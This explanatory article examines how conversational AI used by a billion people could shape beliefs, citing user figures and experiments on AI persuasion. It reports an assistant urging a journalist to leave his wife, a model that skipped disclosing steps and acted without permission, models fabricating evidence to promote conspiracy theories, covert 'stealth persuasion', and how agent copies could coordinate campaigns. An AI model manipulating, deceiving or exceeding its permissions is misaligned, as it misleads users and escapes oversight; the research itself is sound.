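# What a highly capable AI could do through contact with very large numbers of people

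## What does it mean for one AI system to be in contact with a billion people?

Mass influence by conversational AI is a subject within AI safety and AI governance. It concerns what a single AI system could bring about by talking privately with a large share of the world's people at the same time. The systems are assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta AI, which answer questions and carry out small tasks in ordinary language. An assistant can change the world without a robot body or control over machinery, because its users can do physical work, spend money, vote and make decisions in their jobs, and some of them act on what they read. People disagree about how much users act on it and whether anyone could direct the result.

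### Terms

An AI system's *action* is any output it produces. A chatbot's actions are usually text, such as the answer "seven minutes" when a user asks how long to boil an egg. Newer systems also produce outputs that operate software, such as a command that books a table. The *action space* is the set of all outputs, and sequences of outputs, that the system could produce. A chess player has twenty legal first moves, while an assistant writing three paragraphs of advice about a divorce has far more possible responses.

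A *human-mediated action* is a change in the world that a person makes because of what an AI system told them. For example, a driver describes a grinding noise to an AI assistant, which replies that it sounds like a worn brake pad. The assistant produces only text, but the driver takes the car to a garage, where a mechanic changes the brakes.

*Reach* is the number of people a system talks with in a given period. A village doctor who sees ninety patients in a week has a weekly reach of ninety. The period matters because a monthly count includes everyone who talks with the system only once a month.

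*Persuasion* means changing a belief or choice by giving reasons the person can inspect and reject. Suppose a customer is choosing between two phone contracts, and the assistant points out that the one with the cheaper handset costs £80 more over two years. The customer can check the sum and still decide that the nicer phone is worth it. *Manipulation* means changing a belief or choice by deception, or by exploiting a weakness, in a way that bypasses the person's own judgement. The assistant would be manipulating the customer if it falsely added that the offer ends at midnight. Real cases can fall between the two. An assistant might list four true advantages of a contract and leave out the cancellation fee. The customer can't inspect a fact they weren't given, but whether the omission counts as deception depends on why the fee is missing.

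### How many people, and what they ask

OpenAI put ChatGPT's weekly users at 1.2 billion in late September 2026, or roughly one person in seven worldwide, according to the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ's *Число еженедельных пользователей ChatGPT достигло 1,2 миллиарда человек* (2026). At a briefing on 2 December, the company reported more than 1.2 billion weekly users and more than 100 million paying users, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). A table of OpenAI's announcements in the Chinese technology outlet IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026) starts at 100 million weekly users in November 2023 and passes 300 million in December 2024, 800 million in October 2025 and one billion at the end of August 2026.

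Google's assistant has a similar number of users. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced with the company's third-quarter results that the Gemini app had reached one billion users, according to the Associated Press report *Google misses revenue expectations, Alphabet stock sinks in early after-hours trading* (2026). These are monthly users, up 350 million in a year, according to *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026). Meta claimed more than a billion monthly users for Meta AI in autumn 2025. The Polish broadcaster TVN24 repeats that figure in *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia* but warns that monthly counts are not directly comparable with OpenAI's weekly ones. Adding the three companies' figures together would also count some people more than once, because many people use more than one assistant.

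Meta has room to grow in a way that OpenAI does not. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, has said that people use Meta AI most on WhatsApp, according to TheWrap's *For Meta, $10 Billion in Social Media-Related Legal Fees Is a Blip*. Meta (2026) counted 3.64 billion daily users across all its apps that September. Meta can put an assistant in front of all of these users, but the figure doesn't show how many of them talk to one.

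Public counts of messages are older than the counts of users. ChatGPT's traffic rose from 451 million messages a day in June 2024 to 2.6 billion in June 2025, according to a summary of OpenAI's research by the French AI school aivancity. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users that summer, so the average user sent about 26 messages a week, or a handful of short exchanges. The average must hide a wide range, from people who ask one question a week to people who use it all day. At the same rate, 1.2 billion users would send around 4.5 billion messages a day. The true number may be higher, since people use ChatGPT more often the longer they have it, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026).

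Most of this contact is about everyday matters. About 29% of ChatGPT messages ask for practical guidance, including tutoring, which accounts for roughly a tenth of all messages, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. Requests for information grew from 14% to 24%, while writing and editing fell from 36% to 24%. Over the year to June 2025, the share of consumer messages unrelated to work rose from 53% to over 70%, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT usage reaches 700 million users as personal applications dominate platform growth*. OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work* reports that people over 35 send a growing share of messages in nearly every country.

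Political argument is not one of the three big categories, but other messages can still influence what people do, sometimes harmfully. OpenAI sorts messages by purpose into asking, doing and expressing, and "asking" includes requests for both facts and advice. Advice is the most likely starting point for a human-mediated action because people who ask for it generally have a decision to make. The brake pads example is a request for advice, as are questions about whether to see a doctor or leave a job.

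### One model, many conversations

A billion conversations with ChatGPT share a model and a set of instructions, but no single mind remembers them all.

A language model is a very large mathematical function. Its *weights* are numbers that are set during training and stay fixed while people use the model. An early version of ChatGPT had 175 billion of them, according to the Berkeley computer scientist Russell (2023) in *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*. The company that provides the model also writes instructions, which the software places before every conversation. To produce a reply, the model takes the instructions and the conversation so far and computes a probability for each possible next word (strictly, each fragment of a word). The software picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the step until the reply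 is complete.

In symbols, let θ stand for the weights, *s* for the standing instructions and *x*ᵢ for the text of user *i*'s conversation up to that point. The reply to that user is then a random draw

*y*ᵢ ~ P(*y* | *s*, *x*ᵢ; θ).

Only *x*ᵢ differs from one user to the next. Given θ and *s*, the draws are independent. Nothing Anna types enters Ben's conversation, and the copy of the model that answers Ben has no access to what another copy wrote to Anna. But both replies depend on the same θ and the same *s*. If training has left the weights with a slight preference for one remedy for back pain, that preference will turn up wherever people ask about back pain. *Correlated influence* is influence that pushes many people the same way at once because they all talk to the same model.

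"One system" is still a simplification, because a brand name can cover several models. *ChatGPT Tops 1B Weekly Users As OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.6*, from Asianet Newsable, reports that when ChatGPT passed a billion weekly users in August 2026, OpenAI made GPT-5.6 Luna the default for everyone on its Free plan and its low-cost Go plan, while Plus and Pro subscribers had GPT-5.6 Sol. The simplification matters less because only about one weekly user in twelve pays, on the December figures, so whichever model OpenAI makes the default for free accounts will talk with something like a billion people a week. If OpenAI replaces that model, the behaviour all of them encounter changes within days.

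Similar copies are not necessarily coordinated, but some added features would help them coordinate. *Memory*, in these products, means that the software saves notes from a person's earlier conversations and puts them into *x*ᵢ. This lets the system return to a subject over months and build on what worked before with that person, but it does not connect that person with other users. *Shared tools* do, because if one copy can write to a document or web page that another copy later reads, the first copy's output becomes an input to the second, and the draws are no longer independent. *Direct messages* between copies would go further and allow a division of labour, in which one copy reports that an argument has failed with a husband and another tries a different argument on his wife. Copies without any such channel might still act in concert to a degree, since each could work out what the same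 weights would do in a similar situation, but they could not respond to what the others had learned.

Parts of this are already on sale. Mediasat describes OpenAI's "dots" as personal agents that stay switched on, act without a prompt, and watch a user's connected email and calendar for things the user may have missed. Each dot will soon have its own email address, so two friends' dots could agree on a date for dinner. A joint campaign to change people's minds would be a much bigger step, but the dots could coordinate it through the same channel.

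### Broadcasters and social media feeds

Other technologies have reached a billion people. The table sets an assistant beside a broadcaster and a social media feed on four points.

| | Broadcaster | Social media feed | AI assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-way | No | In part: the software registers clicks and viewing time | Yes: a person objects, and the next reply takes up the objection |
| Private | No: anyone can tune in | In part: each feed differs, but other people can usually see the same posts | Largely: other users do not see the exchange |
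| Adapted to the person | Hardly | By choosing among posts that already exist | By composing new text |
| Simultaneous | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Good teachers and doorstep canvassers match the assistant on the first three rows but not the fourth, because they can talk with only one household at a time. The assistant is new because it combines all four.

Privacy probably matters most because it makes problems harder to notice. When a television channel misleads its viewers, rival journalists and regulators can see the same programme, but only one person sees an assistant's misleading reply, and that person has no easy way to find out that a million others received something similar. However, a chatbot is more limited than a feed in which subjects it can raise and with whom, because it mostly responds to questions, while a feed selects what people see. This limit is weaker for agents that act unprompted.

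The feed is also the nearest precedent for influence at this scale, though its effects are unsettled. Russell told the Senate that recommender systems, the software that fills a feed, have "more power over human cognitive intake than any dictator in history". Companies train these systems to maximise clicks or time spent, he argued, and a system gets more clicks from people whose choices it can predict. People with extreme tastes are more predictable, so over a long enough period the training rewards a system for making its users more extreme, although nobody at the company wanted that and the algorithm has no politics. He based this argument on theory and simulation, and added that the platforms' secrecy prevents outsiders from running the large experiments that would test it.

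### Where the influence comes from

An assistant's influence can have quite different origins, and the remedy depends on which one is at work.

Sometimes a person asks the AI to influence someone. An *operator*, a company that builds a product on a model and writes its standing instructions, can tell the assistant on a shop's website to recommend the shop's own brand of paint. Every customer who asks about paint is then affected by an instruction they cannot see. A user can also ask the AI to influence them, for example by talking them out of a cigarette, or to influence somebody else, as when a tenant has it draft a letter that will make the landlord give way. In all these cases the goal comes from a human, and the request exists as text that an investigator could in principle read.

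Training can also give a model a bias that nobody chose. Russell explains that in one phase of ChatGPT's training, people rank possible answers by criteria such as accuracy and politeness, and the system learns from the rankings which answers are good. If the people doing the ranking prefer to hear that they are right, the model will learn to agree too readily. OpenAI has had to work on this problem. Asianet Newsable reports that the August 2026 update gave subscribers a model that offers corrections where mere agreement would mislead. *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023), submitted to a Senate forum that December, gives a graver, hypothetical example, in which chatbots with a slight slant might gradually make their users more hostile to China and so raise the risk of nuclear war "for no good reason".

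The most contested possibility is that a system acquires a goal of its own and chooses its words to advance it. Russell takes this seriously because language models learn by imitating human writing, and people choose their words to achieve aims, such as winning an argument, selling something or getting someone to marry them. A model that imitates those choices closely enough may also pick up the aims, as "modes" that something in a conversation can switch on. As evidence, he cites the exchange in which "Sydney", an early version of GPT-4 inside Microsoft's Bing search engine, declared its love for the journalist Kevin Roose and urged him for pages to leave his wife, even though he kept changing the subject.

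That is one conversation, and a model with no goals might produce the same text by imitating love letters. Even on Russell's reading, the fixation was confined to that conversation. Microsoft responded by ending conversations after five prompts and wiping the context, which makes sense only if nothing carried over from one conversation to the next. Russell also stresses that goals acquired in this way need not agree with one another. The same model might persuade one user that global warming is a serious threat and another that it is a hoax, which would polarize people but change average opinion very little.

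A *long-term planning agent*, an AI system that chooses actions for their consequences over a long period, would be different because it could pursue a single goal through otherwise unrelated conversations. Sydney is not evidence of such an agent, and GPT-6.1 Astra, whose release OpenAI called off in September 2026, is not quite evidence of one either. According to TVN24, Astra departed from its instructions too often, did not always disclose the steps it was taking, and continued with tasks without asking the user's permission. In those cases it was still pursuing the user's goals, but the episode undermines the assumption that written instructions determine what a system will do.

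It can be hard to tell from an AI system's behavior whether it has a habit or a goal. Suppose an assistant keeps recommending a particular news site. If this is just a habit from training, the assistant will continue even after the recommendations stop helping the site. A system that was trying to make the site prosper would change its methods when the old ones failed, perhaps by disparaging a competitor. An observer couldn't distinguish the two from a single conversation, and would need to vary the circumstances and compare many conversations.

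### Early history of the concern

The worry predates products like ChatGPT, which was released in 2022. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed "social manipulation" among the skills that a machine far more intelligent than people could use to gain power over them. Beth Barnes, an AI safety researcher, wrote an essay on the subject, *Risks from AI persuasion*, in 2021.

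It reached a wider public in 2023, largely through Russell. On 2 April, a few weeks after the launch of GPT-4, he published an article in The Guardian calling on governments to step in if technology companies would not see the risks, as the Center for Human-Compatible AI records in *AI has much to offer humanity. It could also wreak terrible harm* (2023). He also recounted that spring asking a researcher who had studied GPT-4 whether the model had developed internal goals of its own. The researcher answered, "We have no idea." At the end of May, Russell told CNN (2023) that nobody knew whether language models had learned goals, or what those goals might be.

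By December Russell had connected the point about goals with the point about numbers. He wrote that daily use of chatbots by hundreds of millions of people could have a significant effect on public opinion in any area. He called the effect unpredictable and did not estimate its size. ChatGPT had about 100 million *weekly* users at the time. Daily use has very probably reached hundreds of millions of people since then, because even 200 million daily users would each have had to send 13 messages a day to produce the traffic of June 2025.

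## How far can a conversation with an AI change what a person believes?

Russell did not quantify the influence he warned about in 2023, but researchers have since measured it for single conversations. After arguing with a chatbot about a policy for about ten minutes, people typically end up around 10 points closer to the chatbot's position on a 0-to-100 scale than people who had no such argument. Most of that shift fades within months.

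### How the experiments work

Almost all the experiments follow the same plan. A participant, usually someone who takes online surveys for pay, reads a statement such as "Britain should bring the railways into public ownership" and rates their agreement from 0 to 100. Software then randomly assigns them to a treatment group or a control group. Each person in the treatment group exchanges messages with a chatbot instructed to argue for the statement, while those in the control group do not. Afterwards everyone rates the statement again.

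The *persuasive effect* is the average shift in stated agreement, in points on the 0–100 scale, against the control group. Writing T for the treatment group, C for the control group and *Y* for a group's average rating,

effect = (*Y*ᵀ after − *Y*ᵀ before) − (*Y*ᶜ after − *Y*ᶜ before).

If agreement rises from 50 to 61 in the treatment group and from 50 to 51 in the control group, the effect is 10 points. Researchers usually fit a regression that predicts each person's second rating from their first rating and their group, which estimates the same effect with less noise.

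The subtraction matters because ratings drift when people answer the same question twice. Ten minutes of chatting with an AI might also change someone's answers whatever the subject, so participants in an *active control* talk to a chatbot too, but about something neutral. The groups then differ only in whether the chatbot tried to persuade them.

An average effect of 10 points could mean that everyone moved 10 points, or that one person in five moved 50 and the rest stayed where they were, so it does not mean that 10% of people changed sides.

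### What makes a chatbot persuasive

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, December 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues investigated which features of an AI make it persuasive. They used 19 language models and 707 political issues, and collected 76,977 responses from adults in the UK. (The paper calls these participants, but one person could complete more than one conversation.) The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and the average effect was 9.4 points.

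Much of that effect doesn't require a conversation. Some participants only read a 200-word message written by GPT-4o or GPT-4.5. Conversation moved people 2.9 points more than the message did with GPT-4o (41% more) and 3.6 points more with GPT-4.5 (52% more), which implies that the messages alone moved people by about 7 points. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. A gain of three points is easy to miss without a very large sample, so the two results may be compatible.

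Larger models were more persuasive, but only slightly. Hackenburg and colleagues measured size by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations in a model's initial training. Each tenfold increase added about 1.6 points. *Post-training*, the later stage in which developers turn a model that only continues text into an assistant, could matter more. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than its August 2024 version, although both are probably the same size. If the trend for size held, a developer would need more than 100 times the compute to get the same improvement from a larger model.

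The researchers also post-trained models specifically to persuade. Their most successful method used a *reward model*, a second model that predicts how far a given reply will shift the other person's opinion. It had learned from 56,283 earlier conversations. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the software sent the one with the highest prediction:

*y*\* = the draft *y*ₖ with the largest *r*(*x*, *y*ₖ),

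where *x* is the conversation so far and *r* is the reward model's prediction. This added 2.3 points to the effect of open-source models. It raised Llama 3.1-8B, which is small enough for a laptop, from about 6 points to 9, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Someone who wants a persuasive AI therefore doesn't need the largest model or the permission of the company that owns it. The same method added only 0.6 points to the leading commercial models, perhaps because their drafts resemble one another and leave the reward model less to choose from.

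Personal data made little difference. The researchers gave some models the participant's initial rating and their written reasons for it, and trained others on data that also included age, gender, party and other details. These methods added 0.4 points on average and never more than one. Argyle and colleagues likewise found no clear benefit from tailoring a message to its reader. This is somewhat reassuring about microtargeting, but nobody in these experiments had a long history with the chatbot. An assistant that has kept notes on a user for two years has far more information than a survey can collect, and these results can't show how persuasive that information could make it.

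Hackenburg and colleagues compared eight prompts, including ones based on storytelling, appeals to the listener's moral values, and deep canvassing, in which the persuader draws out the other person's own experiences. The most effective prompt asked for facts and evidence. Its effect was 10.6 points, against 8.3 for a prompt that simply told the AI to be as persuasive as possible. The moral appeals and deep canvassing did worse than that simple prompt. Across the prompts, each additional fact-checkable claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion. The researchers call the number of such claims in a conversation its *information density*, and they estimate that it explains 44% of the variation in effect across all the conditions they tested.

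That last result is a correlation, because nobody assigned conversations to contain a particular number of claims. For example, a prompt that produces more facts may also produce clearer arguments. Later experiments by the same researchers came closer to isolating the cause.

### Voters in three countries

People may hold firmer opinions about a presidential candidate than about railway ownership. On the day the *Science* paper appeared, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues published a companion study in *Nature*, *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025). They randomly assigned voters to talk with an AI that argued for one of the two leading candidates, according to Science in Poland's *AI chatbots can sway voters more than traditional political ads*. More than 2,300 Americans took part two months before the 2024 election, and 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles took part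 before their countries' 2025 elections, according to the health website The Doctor Will See You Now.

In the United States, the AI that argued for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, and the one that argued for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. The pro-Harris effect was less than half the 9.4-point effect for British policies, but roughly four times the effect of campaign advertisements tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections. David Rand, who co-wrote both papers, told Scientific American that the results go against the prevailing view that it is very hard to change people's minds about politics.

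The American shifts were smaller than those in Canada and Poland. The most likely reason is that Americans already knew the candidates unusually well. Trump had been on the ballot in two previous presidential elections, and after nine years of arguments about him, voters would hear little new from a chatbot. Strong party loyalty may also play a part. The three countries differ in too many other ways for this comparison to distinguish between these explanations.

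These were tests of *overt persuasion*, meaning that participants knew the AI would try to change their minds. Nature Asia (2025) cautions that this makes it unclear whether the effects would recur in a real campaign. Knowing in advance might have made participants more resistant, but they had also agreed to listen, which few voters do.

### AI against skilled human persuaders

A 10-point effect could mean that chatbots are unusually persuasive or just that willing listeners are easy to persuade. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested this by having people and AI systems argue the same cases to the same kind of audience. Their four experiments comprised 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. Nobody told the listeners whether their partner was a human or an AI, and the control group chatted with ChatGPT about a neutral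 topic. The AI persuaders were six commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, instructed to provide information.

The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, four of them world champions. The debaters voted on which policies to argue about, and the researchers paid them to prepare. Others had qualified through a four-round tournament that began with 1,154 online workers. Another 19 were professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, whose median experience was about 10,000 conversations. The best performers in each group could win up to £1,000.

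| Human persuaders | Preparation | Effect of the humans (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | Issues seven days in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | About three hours of live practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | About eight hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | About 16 hours of paid research and seven of practice | 9.7 | 4.1 |

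The AI systems had the largest effect of any group, at about 13 points. Among listeners who initially opposed the policy, 48% of those who talked with an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked with a human, depending on the group. The researchers also estimated each human's effect separately, and none of the 318 estimates exceeded the AI average.

43 of the debaters spent two four-hour coaching sessions with the AI that had beaten them. They could argue with it, read its instructions, see how far each of their own past conversations had moved the listener, and see what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages with about 50% more checkable claims, but their improvement of one point was too small to distinguish from chance.

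The gap closed when the AI had to write about as slowly and briefly as the debaters. The debaters had written about 54 words per message and taken about a minute and a half over each one, while the AI had averaged 294 words and replied in under a second. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore made some of the AI systems wait an average of 92 seconds before replying, and adjusted their instructions daily so that their messages averaged roughly the same length as a debater's. The difference between these constrained systems and the coached debaters was 0.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.7 to +1.6.

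The tie suggests that the AI's lead comes from *throughput*, the amount of text it can deliver in a given time, rather than from a skill in argument that people lack. The constraint cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Listeners' ratings of argument strength and of how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points, while their ratings of how understood they felt and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell by little more than half that. Across the 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims predicted almost 90% of the variation in persuasive effect.

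The number of claims may not be the whole explanation. The experiment changed speed and length together, so it can't show which mattered more. The paper's figures also imply that the coached debaters made only about five checkable claims per conversation, yet they tied with an AI that made 12. They either chose better claims or did something else well. Even if making more claims does persuade people, the data fit three explanations: each claim adds a little, a long list is more likely to include the one argument a particular person cares about, or people take a long list as a sign of a strong case.

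The format also favoured the AI. Participants couldn't paste text into the chat, so debaters had to retype any paragraphs they had prepared. The gap might be smaller in speech, because people talk much faster than they type. No one compared the AI with a listener's friend or doctor, whose advice carries weight for other reasons.

The fourth experiment measured donations instead of opinions. Eighteen canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023, competed with Claude Opus 4.6 to raise money for the same charity. Claude was instructed to explain in concrete terms what a donation achieves. After the conversation, each listener could give away any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average donation by about 7p and Claude increased it by 21p. Claude persuaded more people to give, and those who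 gave were more generous. Giving away part of a £1 bonus that the researchers had just provided is a much smaller commitment than a monthly direct debit, but donors still gave up money, and fundraising was the canvassers' job.

### The cost in accuracy

In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the changes that made models more persuasive generally made them less accurate. The researchers used a language model with web search to check 466,769 claims, and validated a sample of its ratings against those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of the claims as more accurate than not. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to provide information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. With the combination of model, prompt and training that the researchers estimate would be most persuasive, 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared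 with an average of 16%.

Most of the evidence suggests that false claims are no more persuasive than true ones, even though a writer can invent whatever the argument needs. When researchers told Llama 3.1-405B to fabricate information, its accuracy fell slightly but it became no more persuasive. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," Rand told Science News, in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. Models seem to make more errors when they produce more claims, presumably because they use the well-established facts first.

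Falsehoods don't appear to make a persuader less convincing, either. A person has no time to look up 37 claims in the middle of a conversation. In the experiments with debaters and canvassers, listeners' sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05, where 1 would be perfect).

According to Nature Asia's Japanese summary of the voter study, the AI systems that supported the right-wing candidate made more inaccurate claims in all three countries, despite instructions to be truthful. An imbalance in the text the models learned from might explain this, though the fact-checking could also be slanted.

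### Conspiracy theories

Political opinions are rarely just true or false, so those experiments don't show whether an AI can lead people to a false conclusion as easily as to a true one. Conspiracy theories are a better test, and research on them began by asking whether an AI could talk people out of believing them. In a 2024 study, also in *Science*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand had an AI talk to people about a conspiracy theory they believed. A brief conversation reduced the belief substantially, and the reduction lasted. Follow-up work attributed this effect to relevant facts and evidence, which the model could produce for almost any theory a participant named.

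Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested whether the same technique works in reverse. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The researchers told the AI to argue for or against the theory, and in most of the experiments allowed it to lie. A fact-check rated about nine in ten of the theories false.

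The table gives the average change in belief from before to after the conversation. There was no control group, because earlier experiments had found almost no change in people who talked to an AI about something unrelated. People who are unsure are probably also easier to persuade than committed believers or sceptics, so these figures cannot be compared directly with those for political issues.

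| AI system | Change when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against | Share of claims false when it argued for |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o with orders to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

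On average, the AI was not consistently more persuasive when it argued for the truth than when it promoted a conspiracy theory. Standard GPT-4o agreed to promote a conspiracy theory 97% of the time, about as often as a version whose safeguards researchers had removed. Participants rated the AI's arguments as stronger and its information as newer when it promoted a theory than when it argued against one. In the first experiment, their trust in AI also rose more after it had misled them than after it had corrected them. But arguments against the theories were more likely to produce very large changes in belief. In the first experiment, 16% of the people who heard them changed their belief by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments in favour.

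When Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only true claims, it could still argue against conspiracy theories about as well as before, but its power to promote them fell by roughly two-thirds. This was partly because it refused or changed sides in about 15% of the conversations, often after it began listing accurate facts and ended up rebutting the theory. Even when it argued for the theory, it had only about 64% of its previous effect. This helps explain why fabrication added nothing in the political experiments. There are not enough true facts to show that the moon landing was a hoax, but there are usually enough to fill ten minutes on either side of an argument about housing policy.

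The remaining 4.6 points are harder to dismiss. An AI can mislead with only true statements, by picking suggestive facts and leaving out the context that would explain them. This is called *paltering*, and checking each claim separately doesn't catch it. The phone contract with the omitted cancellation fee, from the previous section, is an example.

GPT-5.2 received the same instructions as the other models and the same permission to invent evidence, but it mostly argued against the theory it was supposed to promote, and belief in the theory fell by 14 points. Whether a model misleads people therefore depends on how its developer trains it, not only on how capable it is.

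Changes in private belief also did not match changes in what people were willing to say publicly. The researchers asked participants to write a social media post about the theory before and after the conversation, and to say how likely they would be to share it. Arguments against the theory cut the share of people who would post in its favour by 24 percentage points. Arguments for it raised that share by less than 9 points, and the change was not statistically significant for any model. People may be more careful about what they endorse publicly than about what they half believe, though nobody in the experiment actually posted anything.

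Breaking news is harder for an AI that relies on facts, because few are available. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments, one run 3 to 11 days after the attempt to assassinate Trump in July 2024 and the other about a week after the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. All 1,514 participants held some conspiratorial view of the event. Compared with a chat about something else, conversation with the AI reduced belief in that view by 7.0 points after the Trump shooting and 7.5 after the Kirk shooting.

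Some participants read a list of the known facts instead, and the conversation was about 6 points more effective than the list, so the facts were not enough by themselves. After the Trump shooting, when almost nothing was known about the gunman, the AI used evidence less than it did against older theories. It more often asked questions, pointed to reliable sources and advised people to wait until more was known. Information density strongly predicts persuasion on subjects with plenty of facts, but a chatbot can evidently be useful even when few facts are available.

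### How long the change lasts

Most of the effect wears off. In the 2025 political experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the experiments with debaters and canvassers, Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 of the listeners again after 5 to 10 months. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.4 to 3.3. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. In the Save the Children experiment, the researchers gave people another £1 about four and a half months later, and neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they donated.

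The loss seems to slow down over time. If 60% of the effect disappeared every month, only about 1% would be left after five months, but the follow-up found 14%. The comparison is rough, because the two sets of experiments used different models and issues, but it suggests that some people forget the conversation quickly while a small part of the change lasts. The lasting effect also answers a common objection, that participants just guess what the researchers want and say it, because they would have little reason to keep doing so for ten months.

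Results are mixed on whether debunking carries over to conspiracy beliefs about new events. Two months after the first attempt on Trump's life, a gunman hid on Trump's property and was later charged with attempted assassination. People who had talked to the debunking AI in July were less likely to think that the truth about this new incident would stay hidden. After the Kirk experiment, the researchers asked about a mass shooting at a Michigan church and found no such carry-over, though people who had talked to the AI scored about 3 points lower on belief in conspiracies in general. Beliefs that an AI had induced were easy to undo with an immediate correction, which users misled by a chatbot in ordinary life don't get. In the first experiment on promoting conspiracies, a second conversation that exposed the false claims left participants almost 6 points more sceptical than when they started.

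### Is there a ceiling?

No experiment has found an upper limit on how far a conversation with an AI can change what a person believes. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that an AI with the best combination of features they tested would shift people's views by 15.9 points, or by 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed. These estimates apply only to the techniques of early 2025. Larger models were slightly more persuasive, and the gains continued across the range of sizes tested.

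Adding more claims seems to bring diminishing returns. In the comparison with human persuaders, the effect rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of claims, and tripling the claims from 12 to 37 was associated with about 4 more points. At that rate, another 4 points would take more than 110 claims in one conversation, which few people could follow. Psychologists have also proposed hard limits on how far anyone can be persuaded, but an experiment would have to get much closer to those limits to test them.

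How far an AI can change a person's beliefs also depends on how much that person trusts it. In the conspiracy experiments, people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction, while frequent users were harder to persuade. Political identity made no reliable difference. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026), an experiment in which ChatGPT tried to correct people's misconceptions about economics, also suggests that people give an AI's arguments less weight when they think it is partisan.

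These limits all apply to a single conversation, but many people now talk to the same assistant every day. A second conversation might restore the first one's faded effect, add to it, or bore the listener. Nobody has yet run an experiment to find out which. It is also unclear how many people would spend 14 minutes in a political argument with a chatbot without being paid.

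## How much of that effect survives outside experiments?

Very little of the effect survived in an experiment that followed people through eight weeks of using a chatbot. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) compared a chatbot that covertly argued against its users' opinions with a single open argument of the kind used in survey experiments. The eight weeks had about a tenth as much effect on people's views as the single conversation.

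### Eight weeks with a biased chatbot

Joshua Kalla, a political scientist at Yale, randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a custom-built chatbot that argued against each person's existing view on an economic policy, but only when the topic came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot. The third also used an unmodified chatbot, then had one overtly persuasive conversation.

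The custom-built chatbot practised *stealth persuasion*, which means arguing for one side when a topic comes up without telling the user. Suppose the policy were a higher minimum wage, and a user who favoured it asked for help with a café's budget. The chatbot would draw up the budget, but might add that wage rises often lead small cafés to cut staff. A user who opposed the policy might instead read that better pay keeps staff from leaving.

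| | Change in attitude (standard deviations) | Change on a two-way policy question (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of stealth persuasion | 0.034 | 1 |
| One overt conversation | 0.36 | 21 |

A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread around the average. If answers on a 0–100 scale had a standard deviation of 28 points, the overt conversation would have moved people by 10 points and the stealth chatbot by 1. The right-hand column shows how many people switched sides on the question, so the stealth chatbot converted about one user in a hundred.

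Unusual stubbornness among the participants doesn't explain the small stealth effect, because the overt conversation shifted their views by 21 points. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found a similar effect in an ordinary survey experiment, where chatbots raised support for giving illegal immigrants cheaper in-state college tuition by 20 percentage points.

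The stealth estimate is reported to three decimal places, but it is not that precise. If the groups were the same size, each had about 1,050 people, and chance could easily produce a difference of 0.05 standard deviations between groups of that size. The true effect could be zero or more than twice the estimate, but it is very unlikely to be close to 0.36.

### Why the stealth effect was so small

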